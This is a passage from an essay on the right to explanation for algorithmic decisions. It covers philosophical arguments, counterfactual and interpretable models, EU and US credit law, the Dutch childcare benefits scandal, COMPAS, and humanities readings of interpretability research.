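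He argues that any power over others is suspect to begin with, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some people above others, and takes control of shared life away from the community. To justify their power, the powerful must use it for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to exercise it. For governing power, they have that right only if the community has authorised them democratically.

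People can't hold the powerful to these standards if power is exercised in secret, so Lazar adds a *publicity requirement*, under which a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to work out whether those in power meet them. He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, using a computer that notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Even if the stranger is a constable, nobody can confirm it, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. The publicity requirement creates the duty to explain, because the public can't check procedures and authorisation unless the powerful can say how they reached their decisions and who made them.

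Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person a decision affects, whereas Lazar's duty is owed mainly to the political community. An institution could therefore satisfy Lazar's duty by being *able* to explain its decisions when asked, and often by explaining the whole system instead of each case. A lender that explained its system only to a regulator might do much to meet this duty and still leave a refused applicant with no idea what to do next.

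Lazar wants explanations to cover the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats like cases alike, and who is responsible for it. He also wants to know whether a small change in the input would have reversed the result, and whether the engineers chose arbitrarily between models that performed equally well. Suppose a lender could have used either of two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on savings. If it used the income model and refused an applicant who had only savings, even a perfect account of that model would leave out the lender's choice between the two, which decided her case.

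He does not think the public needs a detailed account of a network's internal workings. Most items on his list require good records and a willingness to disclose them. Interpretability research is needed for the rest, such as showing that a model relies on features relevant to the decision and that its answers are robust.

### Objections to a right to explanation

A patient would probably choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors can explain, and some philosophers conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar replies that this choice is reasonable in medicine because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors usually want the same thing. None of this is reliably true of systems that exercise power. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a risk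 score, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have reoffended, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lazar's reply works well for lending and bail, but it also means accepting that opacity is tolerable where trials, trust and shared interests are all present.

Human decision makers are opaque too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Lazar thinks this matters less than it seems, because an institution can show, without reading anyone's mind, what procedure its staff followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them. He would ask the same of an institution that uses a neural network.

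Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) attack the right to an explanation most directly. In *No right to an explanation*, they argue that it does not exist in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that political decisions need publicly acceptable reasons, and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people care about. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

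Much depends on how rare those cases are, and on whether recipients can use what they are told. If a clerk copies someone else's late payments into an applicant's file, an audit of the lender's overall results will not reveal the mistake. A staff member who reviewed the file would catch it without any explanation, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg. But the applicant has to suspect a mistake before she asks for a review, and a letter mentioning late payments she never made would give her a reason to suspect one. Since nobody knows beforehand whose case will be the rare one, a defender of the right can argue that everyone needs the protection.

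Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. This is a problem for anyone who thinks algorithms are a special case, but Vredenburgh doesn't think they are. One of her main examples is the American requirement that government agencies publish their reasons for a proposed rule and invite comments, whatever methods they used to arrive at it.

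*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) raises a more technical doubt that the explanations people have moral reasons to want can be extracted from automated systems, which may be difficult or impossible. A refused loan applicant wants to know the lender's reasons, but a network may have nothing that corresponds to a reason. Taylor considers judging such systems by their outcomes instead. This would help a regulator looking for discrimination more than an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Counterfactual explanations and readable models are the two main attempts to give applicants information they can use.

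### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "you would have got the loan if you had had savings". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result in future.

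To find one, a program looks for an altered input x′ that gets the desired score y′ and stays close to the real input x. It minimises

λ (F(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d measures the distance between the two inputs and a larger λ makes reaching the desired score more important. The program needs to run the model, but the applicant never has to see its weights, so the lender can keep them secret. An examiner with access can check the explanation by entering the altered input and seeing whether the result changes.

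An applicant with neither a steady income nor savings, whose input is (0, 0), applies to the earlier lender that requires only one of them. Her score is 0, and either (1, 0) or (0, 1) would raise it to 1. Feature attribution would be a poor explanation for her. Measured from a successful applicant at (1, 1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give her (−½, −½), and she could easily conclude that she has to fix both problems. As before, they give the same result for the lender that requires both. Counterfactuals distinguish the two lenders, because only (1, 1) succeeds with the second.

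An explanation could give the applicant either of two changes: to (1, 0), by finding a steady job, or to (0, 1), by building up savings. Either would be a true answer, and the two are equally close if the program counts each step as the same distance. Software that reports only one might pick whichever it finds first. A lender could break the tie by deciding that finding a steady job is twice as hard as building up savings. The distances would then be 2 and 1, and the program would report savings. That decision is a judgement about the applicant's life. If she cares for a disabled child, she may find it easier to save with a relative's help than to take a job. Another applicant may find the job easier because she has one starting next month and her debts use up anything she puts aside.

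Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among people. This stops the result from depending on whether income is in pounds or pence, but it also treats widely varying features as easy to change, including age, which nobody can change.

The lender's interests may also differ from the applicant's. A bank that sells savings accounts has a reason to recommend saving. If the applicant has a steady income that the bank's records omit, a letter that mentions only savings would describe the model accurately but hide the mistake she most needs to find. With two features, the bank could report both options. If a model had 20 such features and any three were enough for approval, there would be 1,140 possible sets of three, and someone would have to choose which to show her. That choice involves values, and the applicant should at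 least be able to say which changes are possible for her.

Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from counterfactuals about a model, which describe what would change its output. She wants applicants to learn what helps people repay loans, so that they improve their finances and not just the features the model measures. Lipton's borrowers, who raised their scores by asking for higher credit limits, followed a counterfactual that was accurate about the model but did not improve their finances. General advice about repayment could also fail an applicant if the model's output depends on something else, so Vredenburgh would have lenders state their rules too.

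Lazar would also use counterfactuals to check for discrimination, by changing a person's race in the input and keeping everything relevant the same. He acknowledges that this check has limits, because a model can infer race from other features, and race is so bound up with the rest of a person's life that there may be no meaningful way to vary it alone.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders and courts should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, the other 10% receive a false account and have no way of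 knowing that it is false.

One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no rearrest. On data from Florida, this short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

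A 30-year-old defendant with two prior offences can see at once that a record wrongly listing four would change the prediction about her. She needs no explanation method, and nobody has to choose which facts to show her. She can also see that the model's rules count being young and male against people, and can ask whether a court should do that. Even though the rules are fully visible, the court would still have to justify using them.

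Rudin argues that when the inputs are already meaningful facts, such as age or income, a simple model is often as accurate as an opaque one. Many prediction problems have a large number of roughly equally accurate models, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her case is persuasive for credit scores and bail but weaker for photographs and free text, where single pixels and words mean little. For example, an employer that uses a language model to read job applications could not replace it with a short list of rules without changing what it assesses. Even when a simple model is available, it helps only people who are allowed to see how it works.

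### What the law requires

According to *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (2025), the United States, Canada, the European Union, China and Poland already give credit applicants a right to explanation in certain circumstances. The European and American rights differ considerably.

In the European Union, people's rights over automated decisions come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her obtain "meaningful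 information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, said that it does, whether or not anyone uses the phrase. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article about the AI Act that shares its title with Vredenburgh's, still read the GDPR as giving people information about automated decision-making but no substantive right to a detailed explanation.

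Credit scoring raised a further problem because the company that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the customer. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without that ruling, an agency could have denied making any decisions, while the lender claimed not to know how the score was calculated.

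In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the right requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A customer was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low. An Austrian court ruled that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or even adequately explained why it could not. When the authorities had to enforce that ruling, another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

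The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations.

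The words "actually applied" affect the choice of method. LIME, for example, produces a simple imitation of a model, which may describe a procedure the company never used. A company relying on such an imitation would at least have to show that it is faithful to the model in the applicant's case. The judgment does not specify how to measure faithfulness, or which counterfactual to report when there are several. For the applicant at (0, 0), an explanation that mentions only savings describes one change that would work, but does not really explain how the lender used her data.

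Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its calculations were a trade secret. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, an Austrian provision that generally removed the right of access where it would endanger such secrets is incompatible with EU law. Under the judgment, a company that claims a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* calls this an *in camera* procedure, meaning one held behind closed doors. In Bovens's terms, the authority or court is a forum that receives full information even when the person receives only part of it, though it may not be able to make sense of a neural network.

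Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use high-risk AI systems. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly and adversely affects someone, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer consults a score before refusing someone. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that this list includes credit scoring but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

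The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, made the starting date of Article 86 open to argument. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) says that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change and that the Omnibus postponed only particular obligations and categories of system. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Article 86 is among the Act's provisions on remedies, not in the chapter that sets those rules, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the rules defining the category apply, which would delay the right until December 2027.

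Whenever it starts to apply, Article 86 will require less of interpretability methods than its wording might suggest. A lender can describe a score's role in a decision by saying who saw it and how much weight they gave it. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" may require saying something about the model, but the Act does not specify a method or how detailed or faithful the explanation must be.

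American law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, a creditor that rejects an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and that the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, issued circulars saying that creditors must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that they may not just pick the closest item on a sample form. The circulars interpret the law and the agency can withdraw them, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation.

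For creditors that use a scoring system, the commentary also suggests selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. This is the problem of choosing a baseline again. Suppose an applicant has −0.8 points for late payments and 0.3 for accounts in good standing. If people who just passed average −0.4 and 0.9, she falls short by 0.4 on late payments and 0.6 on accounts, so accounts come first. If all applicants average −0.2 and 0.6, her shortfalls are 0.6 and 0.3, so late payments come first. With dozens of factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine whether a factor appears in the notice.

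Neither calculation works directly for a network that does not assign separate points to each factor. The creditor would need an attribution method, and the choice of method would affect which reasons the creditor reports. The applicant at (0, 0) might receive a notice listing "no steady income" and "insufficient savings". Both reasons would be accurate, but she could spend a year trying to fix both without knowing that fixing either one would have got her the loan.

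## Interpretability and the politics of who is kept from knowing

Political critics of interpretability research think most of the attention should go to decisions about what a model rewards, who may inspect it, and whether to use it at all. A lender could give every applicant it refuses a perfect explanation and still make these decisions alone. In the critics' view, institutions create and maintain opacity, and the people with the least power to object usually end up knowing the least.

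Choices made well before anyone trains a network limit what a welfare claimant can later find out about a decision. An agency decides to automate part of its work, perhaps to save money or catch fraud, then invites bids and picks a supplier. The contract may let the supplier keep the system's workings secret even from the agency, which leaves officials unable to answer a claimant's questions. If only a few companies own the data and computing power the job needs, the agency has little leverage over those terms. Researchers cannot find these choices by examining the model's weights.

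A perfectly explained model can be part of an unaccountable arrangement. Even if researchers solved the technical problem completely, and the agency could show a claimant exactly how each fact about her raised her fraud score, she would still have no vote on the system, no copy of the contract, no way to opt out and no forum, in Bovens's sense, that could suspend it.

### Secrets about goals

Some opacity that looks technical may really be commercial. Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, argues that a company's predictive model often can't give a good reason for treating one person as it did because nobody built it to have one. The company built it to do well on average across a mass of cases. He illustrates this with an insurer that compares a new model with its old procedure, and his formula fits a lender equally well:

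ΔP = Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) Vᵢ.

Aᵢ is 1 if the new model accepts applicant i and 0 if it refuses her, Bᵢ is defined the same way for the old procedure, and Vᵢ is the profit or loss she would bring as a customer. Suppose the new model accepts one applicant the old procedure would have refused, who brings in $500, and refuses another the old procedure would have accepted, who would have cost the lender $300. The gain is (1 − 0) × 500 + (0 − 1) × (−300) = $800. An applicant whom both refuse adds nothing to the sum, even if she would have brought in $20.

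Mühlhoff concludes that companies will correct an old bias only when doing so pays. He is probably right, but the reason is that the lender never learns V for people it refuses. Lending to a few of them to find out may cost more than a small group of customers is worth. The comparison with the old procedure does not explain the problem, because B is fixed. The model that maximises ΔP therefore also maximises total profit, and accepting the last applicant would add $20.

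This leads him to a useful demand that companies disclose what data they use to retrain their systems, how they weigh different errors and what goals they are pursuing. Explaining each decision may require a different kind of model, but companies can easily disclose these facts, which they usually keep as trade secrets. The mismatch Burrell describes between machine learning and human reasoning then matters less than secrecy, which a law could end.

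### Looking inside and looking across

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether seeing a system is enough to govern it. They think most calls for transparency assume that observation produces insight, and that insight produces the knowledge needed to hold someone to account. They list ten ways this process can fail.

Several limits of disclosure involve power. Disclosure can shame an institution into changing only if it is vulnerable to shame, and the companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood demands for openness. An organisation can also comply with a disclosure requirement by burying the one page that matters in hundreds of reams of paper. Even honest disclosure leaves individuals to seek out the information, interpret it and decide what to do. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability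 without a critical audience.

Even the source code and all the training data would give only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning. Disclosure can also harm vulnerable people by exposing them to hostile authorities.

Ananny and Crawford conclude that looking inside a system is "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient". A regulator who finds that a lender refuses nearly everyone from one district may be able to order it to stop without seeing the model's weights. But they accept that holding a system to account may sometimes require access to its code. Bovens's definition of accountability already implies that transparency is insufficient.

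Ananny and Crawford would have investigators look *across* a system, at its people, institutions, data and machines and how these affect one another. They base this partly on a philosophical view that people achieve truth through relations, rather than finding it inside the machine. The practical argument doesn't need that view. Someone who thinks there is a fact about what a network computes can agree that we can't learn from it who can switch the network off. Ananny and Crawford also turn each limit into a question for investigators. For instance, they ask whether anyone should build a system whose failures even people with full access can't explain.

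### Does explainable AI change the subject?

Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, directs a related criticism at explainable AI, the research field that tries to make models understandable through simpler models, text and pictures. She argues that it depoliticises transparency, roughly as follows:

1. The field locates opacity in the algorithm and offers transparency as the cure.
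2. When an algorithm discriminates, people then see it as broken and ask experts to repair it. Nobody has to defend the decision to use it.
3. Experts decide what needs explaining and to whom, so the people whom the system harms must become experts themselves or stay out of the discussion.
4. An argument about power has become an argument about engineering. This is a political result, although it looks neutral.

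The second step is the most persuasive. Officials who promise to fix a biased fraud detector have already decided, without saying so, that there will be one. The evidence for the last step is weak. Stamboliev relies mostly on how researchers describe their goals, but a field can study one problem without stopping anyone from debating another. She does not want to abandon explainable AI, and says citizens can't deal with opaque systems without some transparency.

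She proposes involving citizens before a system goes into use, through public debates, votes or trial runs that they evaluate. She points to a citizens' council in Berlin, chosen by lot, that discusses climate policy. She also describes an Austrian algorithm designed to recommend training and job offers to unemployed people. An early test showed that it discriminated against women and people over 50, and by her account, protests from the media, campaigners and academics kept it out of use. This supports her case for public opposition, but the opposition depended on a test that had revealed what the system did.

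Other critical theorists are more hopeful about the demand for explanation. Once people have a legal right to an explanation, an institution has to give some account of its system, and people can compare that account with what the institution does. Philosophers call this *immanent critique*, which means judging something by the standards it claims for itself. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, a single customer's request for an explanation led the EU's highest court to limit what companies may withhold.

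These theorists also worry that companies will design explanations to persuade people, or merely to satisfy lawyers. The right is therefore worth much more if people can challenge the explanation as well as the decision.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps parents pay for formal childcare. Over several years its tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

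The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated how the benefits branch of the tax office had used applicants' nationality. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit. The branch used a *risk classification model* to choose which applications staff would check by hand, and until July 2018 the model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen. In July 2020 the authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The branch had not needed the information, because it had less intrusive ways to do its job. The responsible minister, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), told parliament she agreed with the authority's conclusions.

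The system was opaque to different people in different ways. Parents often could not find out why officials were investigating them or what they had supposedly done wrong. Stamboliev reports that the staff who used the model did not know how it reached its results and could not check them. In November and December 2021, parliament received letters about how the model worked. In April 2022, it received an analysis of whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019, in a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). These official accounts came after the main political consequence, the fall of the government.

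A faithful explanation would still have been valuable. Suppose an applicant without Dutch citizenship had scored just high enough for selection. A counterfactual explanation might have shown her that the model would not have selected her if she had been a Dutch citizen. She could hardly have had better evidence for a discrimination complaint. Stamboliev concedes that explaining the model to officials might have stopped it sooner, though she calls this speculation.

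Another indicator, the "age" of an applicant's citizen service number, would have been easier to miss. The 2022 letter discusses it as another way nationality entered the model. Someone born in the Netherlands today gets this number around birth, while an immigrant gets it when registering as a resident. A feature attribution could show exactly how much the indicator contributed, but a reader who didn't know how the numbers are issued might think it harmless.

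But much of the injustice happened after selection. Officials often reclaimed a family's entire benefit because of a small error. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't prove it had paid €500 of its own share might owe the full €10,000. That rule was not part of the model. Staff could also look up applicants' second nationality in the office's systems, and an account of the model would not have shown that they could.

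Explaining the model would have told some families nothing about their own cases, because their troubles did not begin with it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 such families, whom fraud investigators had pursued because they used the same childminding agency.

Parents and their lawyers, the Ombudsman, members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws exposed the affair, mainly through complaints, documents and persistent questions. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020. The data protection authority could reach its finding without tracing the model's calculations, by establishing that the office used nationality and asking whether it had to.

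The law remained uncertain even then. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, but here a model selected people for checks and a person made the final decision. In 2024 the government was still seeking advice on such tools for tax returns and benefits, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens responded with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

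### A trade secret in court

The Dutch state ran its own model and told the public little about it. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, everyone in the courtroom knew that information was being withheld. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, a high-risk score from COMPAS. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret.

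The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal records used to calculate the score, and that the score had not determined the sentence. It required future reports to carry warnings, including one that the method is proprietary, but a judge who reads that warning still can't see how the score works.

Outsiders learned a good deal without seeing the formula. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Florida with what happened to them later. As Mühlhoff recounts, 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had scored as high risk, compared with 23% of the White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants had scored as low risk. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. When the groups'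 rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards of fairness. Inspecting the formula won't settle which standard a court should prefer.

Mühlhoff's deeper objection is to predicting reoffending at all. The factors that raise someone's risk, such as poverty, unemployment and past discrimination, are unequally distributed by race. A short list of readable rules like Rudin's would end the secrecy but would not answer this objection.

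### How to investigate an institution

Researchers who study institutions need different methods from those who study neural networks. They can start by requesting records, which is how ProPublica got its COMPAS scores from a sheriff's office. But an agency can disclose only what it has stored. Ananny and Crawford cite the worry that a program might compute a stand-in for someone's race in temporary memory and then discard it, leaving nothing to disclose.

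Litigation can go further, because a court can order an unwilling company to hand over documents and answer questions. But it is slow, and *Loomis* shows that a court may accept the company's secrecy.

Studying procurement means reading the bids, contracts and budgets behind a system. These can show who asked for it, what counted as success and whether the buyer has the right to inspect it. They may also reveal incentives that nobody could discover by examining the model. Stamboliev reports, for example, that the Dutch government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud, which could help explain why officials were slow to question the results.

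Ethnographers spend long periods in a workplace watching what people do. If an agency's rules allow caseworkers to overrule a risk score, an ethnographer might find that they almost never do, because each exception needs a written justification and a manager's signature. In practice, the score would then determine most of the decisions.

The people a system affects can also run their own audits. A hundred parents who compare letters may notice a pattern that one parent could not, but they could misread it. If 60 of the hundred are immigrants, the office may be targeting immigrants, or the group may have found its members through an immigrant association. They need figures for all applicants to tell the difference, and usually only the office has those. Online services are easier to test from outside. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee, wrote a program that followed the site's recommendations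 and counted the words in their titles. He concluded, without ever seeing the algorithm, that YouTube was amplifying divisive and conspiratorial videos.

### What these methods leave out

None of these methods can show what a network computes, and some harms come from that computation. Even if a lender published its contracts, meeting minutes and training goals, so that everyone knew what it wanted, its network could still have learned a shortcut that nobody wanted or noticed.

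Ananny and Crawford give an example that supports this reply. Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas", and engineers with full access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford conclude that access is not enough, but an interpretability researcher could take the same case as a reason to develop better methods. Institutional critics can fairly ask why the company released the software without adequate testing. The answer may explain how the harm reached the public, but it will not identify what an engineer needs to repair.

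The two kinds of opacity can also make each other worse. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) points out that governments create bureaucracies because rulers can't be everywhere at once. Bureaucracies become hard to follow, so governments add auditors and courts to check them. When an office starts using large language models, the models replace steps that people could once follow.

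Schliesser worries most that language models will make it harder to learn from failure. After a plane crash, investigators reconstruct the cause from the flight recorder and the wreckage. One commenter on his essay added that a ruler could always send someone to question the clerks after something went wrong. When a language model is involved in a failure, investigators may establish that its output contributed, but not what inside the model produced that output. Schliesser thinks language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder. That is slightly overstated, because an office can log every prompt, model version and answer, and circuit tracing can recover some of a model's internal steps. But the logs don't show what happened inside the model, and the tracing is incomplete.

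The Dutch model had an indicator for citizenship that a regulator could find and object to. If the benefits office had instead used a language model to read each parent's whole file, there might have been no such indicator, and the model could still have inferred nationality from a surname or writing style. A regulator would then have needed the legal power to obtain the model and a technical method for finding out what it had inferred.

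## Interpretability as reading: the view from the humanities

Suppose a regulator examined a benefits office's language model and found a component that was most active on files with foreign surnames, translated documents and recent changes of address. Someone would still have to say what the component represented. "Nationality", "recent arrival" and "complicated paperwork" would all fit, and a court might treat the first very differently from the last. Some scholars in the humanities think this step is a kind of reading. In their view, what people find in a model depends partly on the instrument they use, what they already know and why they are looking.

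### Hermeneutics and the hermeneutic circle

Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) says that it first dealt with poets and sacred texts, and later became a philosophical movement that treats interpretation as the basis of all understanding. *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic problem as how to know whether an interpretation is good.

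The best-known idea in hermeneutics is the hermeneutic circle. A reader uses each line of a poem to work out what the whole poem is about, and uses that understanding to reinterpret each line. A description of snow may seem to be about the weather until the last stanza mentions a funeral. The reader then goes back to the snow, sees it as an image of grief, and may revise their view of the ending too.

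Researchers do much the same when they label a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found. They read a few passages where the feature is very active and guess, say, that it represents hesitation. Further passages turn out to be polite refusals, so they change the label and reread the first few. The process is circular, but it can still make progress because any new passage may contradict the current guess.

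The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey distinguished explaining a thing from understanding it. In Demichelis's example, describing a castle's materials and building techniques can explain it, but understanding it requires working out why its builders wanted a castle in that place at that time. The philosopher Don Ihde thought that scientists increasingly have to interpret as well as explain, because they know many things only through instruments. Researchers constructed the famous picture of a black hole, for instance, from the data of eight radio telescopes.

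People also study networks through instruments that someone has to set up. The same loan applicant's attribution was (½, ½) with one baseline and (0, 0) with another. Demichelis concludes that attribution methods interpret a model rather than explain it, because they only estimate how much each variable matters. That isn't quite right, since integrated gradients divides a difference in scores almost exactly. The interpretation happens before the calculation, when someone picks the baseline, and after it, when someone says what the numbers mean.

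*Interpretation; or, AI's Missing Algorithm*, an essay on AI and literary studies, takes up the media theorist Florian Cramer's argument that data analysis always involves interpretation, starting with the decision about which data to collect. Data analysts often overlook these interpretive steps. They treat interpretation as a fault to remove, often by adding another algorithm, which someone then has to interpret.

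These points make a good case for seeing interpretability as reading. Weights come without labels, so researchers must choose an instrument, describe its results in words they already have, and judge whether the description is good enough for their purpose. Researchers who chose differently could produce a different but equally careful account.

### Lens, mirror and diffraction

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, take this view much further. They find three assumptions behind most explainable AI:

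1. The explanandum exists within the model.
2. People can discover and access at least some explananda.
3. The tools and the person using them have a negligible effect on the explanandum.

They reject all three, drawing on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad. Barad starts from an experiment in which particles pass through two narrow slits and build up a pattern of light and dark bands on a screen. If the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through, the pattern disappears. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that what people observe depends on the measuring apparatus. Barad extends this to all knowledge, and holds that observer, apparatus and object have no fixed boundaries until a particular measurement temporarily separates them.

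Morreale and colleagues use three pictures from optics to show what different methods assume. In their notation, M is the model, A the tool, H the human interpreter and C the context.

| Picture | What the tool is supposed to do | In symbols | Methods they read this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Show the model's content without distortion | M′ = φ(M), where φ changes almost nothing | Saliency maps, influence functions |
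| Mirror | Give a partial or distorted reflection | M̃ = φ(M, A), where φ does change things | SHAP, LIME, circuits |
| Diffraction | Take part in producing what it measures | δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ) | Contrastive and counterfactual explanations, interactive debugging |

Each δᵢ is one explanation, produced by one combination of tool, person and context. Nobody could calculate it, because D has no formula. The notation only means that changing any of the four ingredients may change the explanation.

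Saliency maps fit the lens metaphor because people take them to show where the model "looked". Morreale and colleagues reply that a heat map is only coloured pixels until someone interprets it, for example as showing that the network has learned to associate this region with cats. The randomisation tests partly support them, since viewers can read meaning into an outline that depends little on the network's training. But Adebayo and colleagues exposed that mistake by treating the map as a claim about the network that could be false, so their tests also rely on the first assumption.

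SHAP has a reputation for objectivity because Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a certain set of axioms. Morreale and colleagues read Shapley values as a mirror, a simplified account that flattens the model's reasoning. The loan example supports this reading, since the applicant's Shapley values were the same under three lenders with different rules.

Circuits involve several successive simplifications. The last groups similar features into a "supernode" with a single label, which Morreale and colleagues call an approximation of an approximation. They examined a supernode that Anthropic's researchers had labelled "Michael Jordan" and found that some of its features were more active for Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson and air conditioners than for the basketball player.

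This is close reading at its most useful, because anyone who saw only the label in the finished diagram would miss the problem. Morreale and colleagues also read the researchers' prose closely, and note where the researchers admit that the labels are imperfect and that the replacement model may not have learned the same mechanisms as the original.

They go too far when they use the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's idea of a copy without an original to conclude that the model vanishes behind its simplified version. The original model still exists and can be tested, and Anthropic's researchers tested it in the Dallas experiment.

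The analogy with quantum physics also has limits, because computing saliency maps doesn't change a network's weights. The third assumption therefore holds for the network's computation, but often not for the explanation people end up with.

The third picture, diffraction, suits methods that openly include the person asking. An applicant who asks why the lender refused her *instead of* approving her has chosen the comparison that the answer must explain. Morreale and colleagues suggest comparing several such explanations, and say that an explanation becomes more credible when different methods repeatedly arrive at it.

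This is sensible advice, but it fits awkwardly with their theory. If four methods all point to a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, the simplest explanation is that the network already relied on the watermark before anyone looked. The network depends on those pixels even if no human reader is there to call them a watermark. Agreement is also weak evidence when the methods are nearly the same, as gradients and SmoothGrad are.

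### An interface that keeps rival explanations

Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, all at Sony AI, illustrate their proposal with a program that generates music from written prompts. Most explanation tools present a single result, but their interface would let people vary the prompt, the training data, the version of the model and the explanation method, then compare the results and one another's notes. They imagine three users of this interface.

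A developer wants to know what a music model has learned about "sacred" music. She asks it for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony, then changes "sacred" to "religious", or removes one region's recordings from the training data. Listeners with different backgrounds note how the music's sense of sacredness changes. The comparison might show that the word "sacred" produces organs and choirs only when the training data include that region's recordings. This could mean that the data reflect a colonial idea of what counts as sacred.

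That example contains two kinds of finding. An ordinary experiment shows whether the organs disappear along with the recordings, and the result should be the same whoever runs it. Judging whether the pattern is colonial requires knowledge of music and history, and well-informed people may disagree about it.

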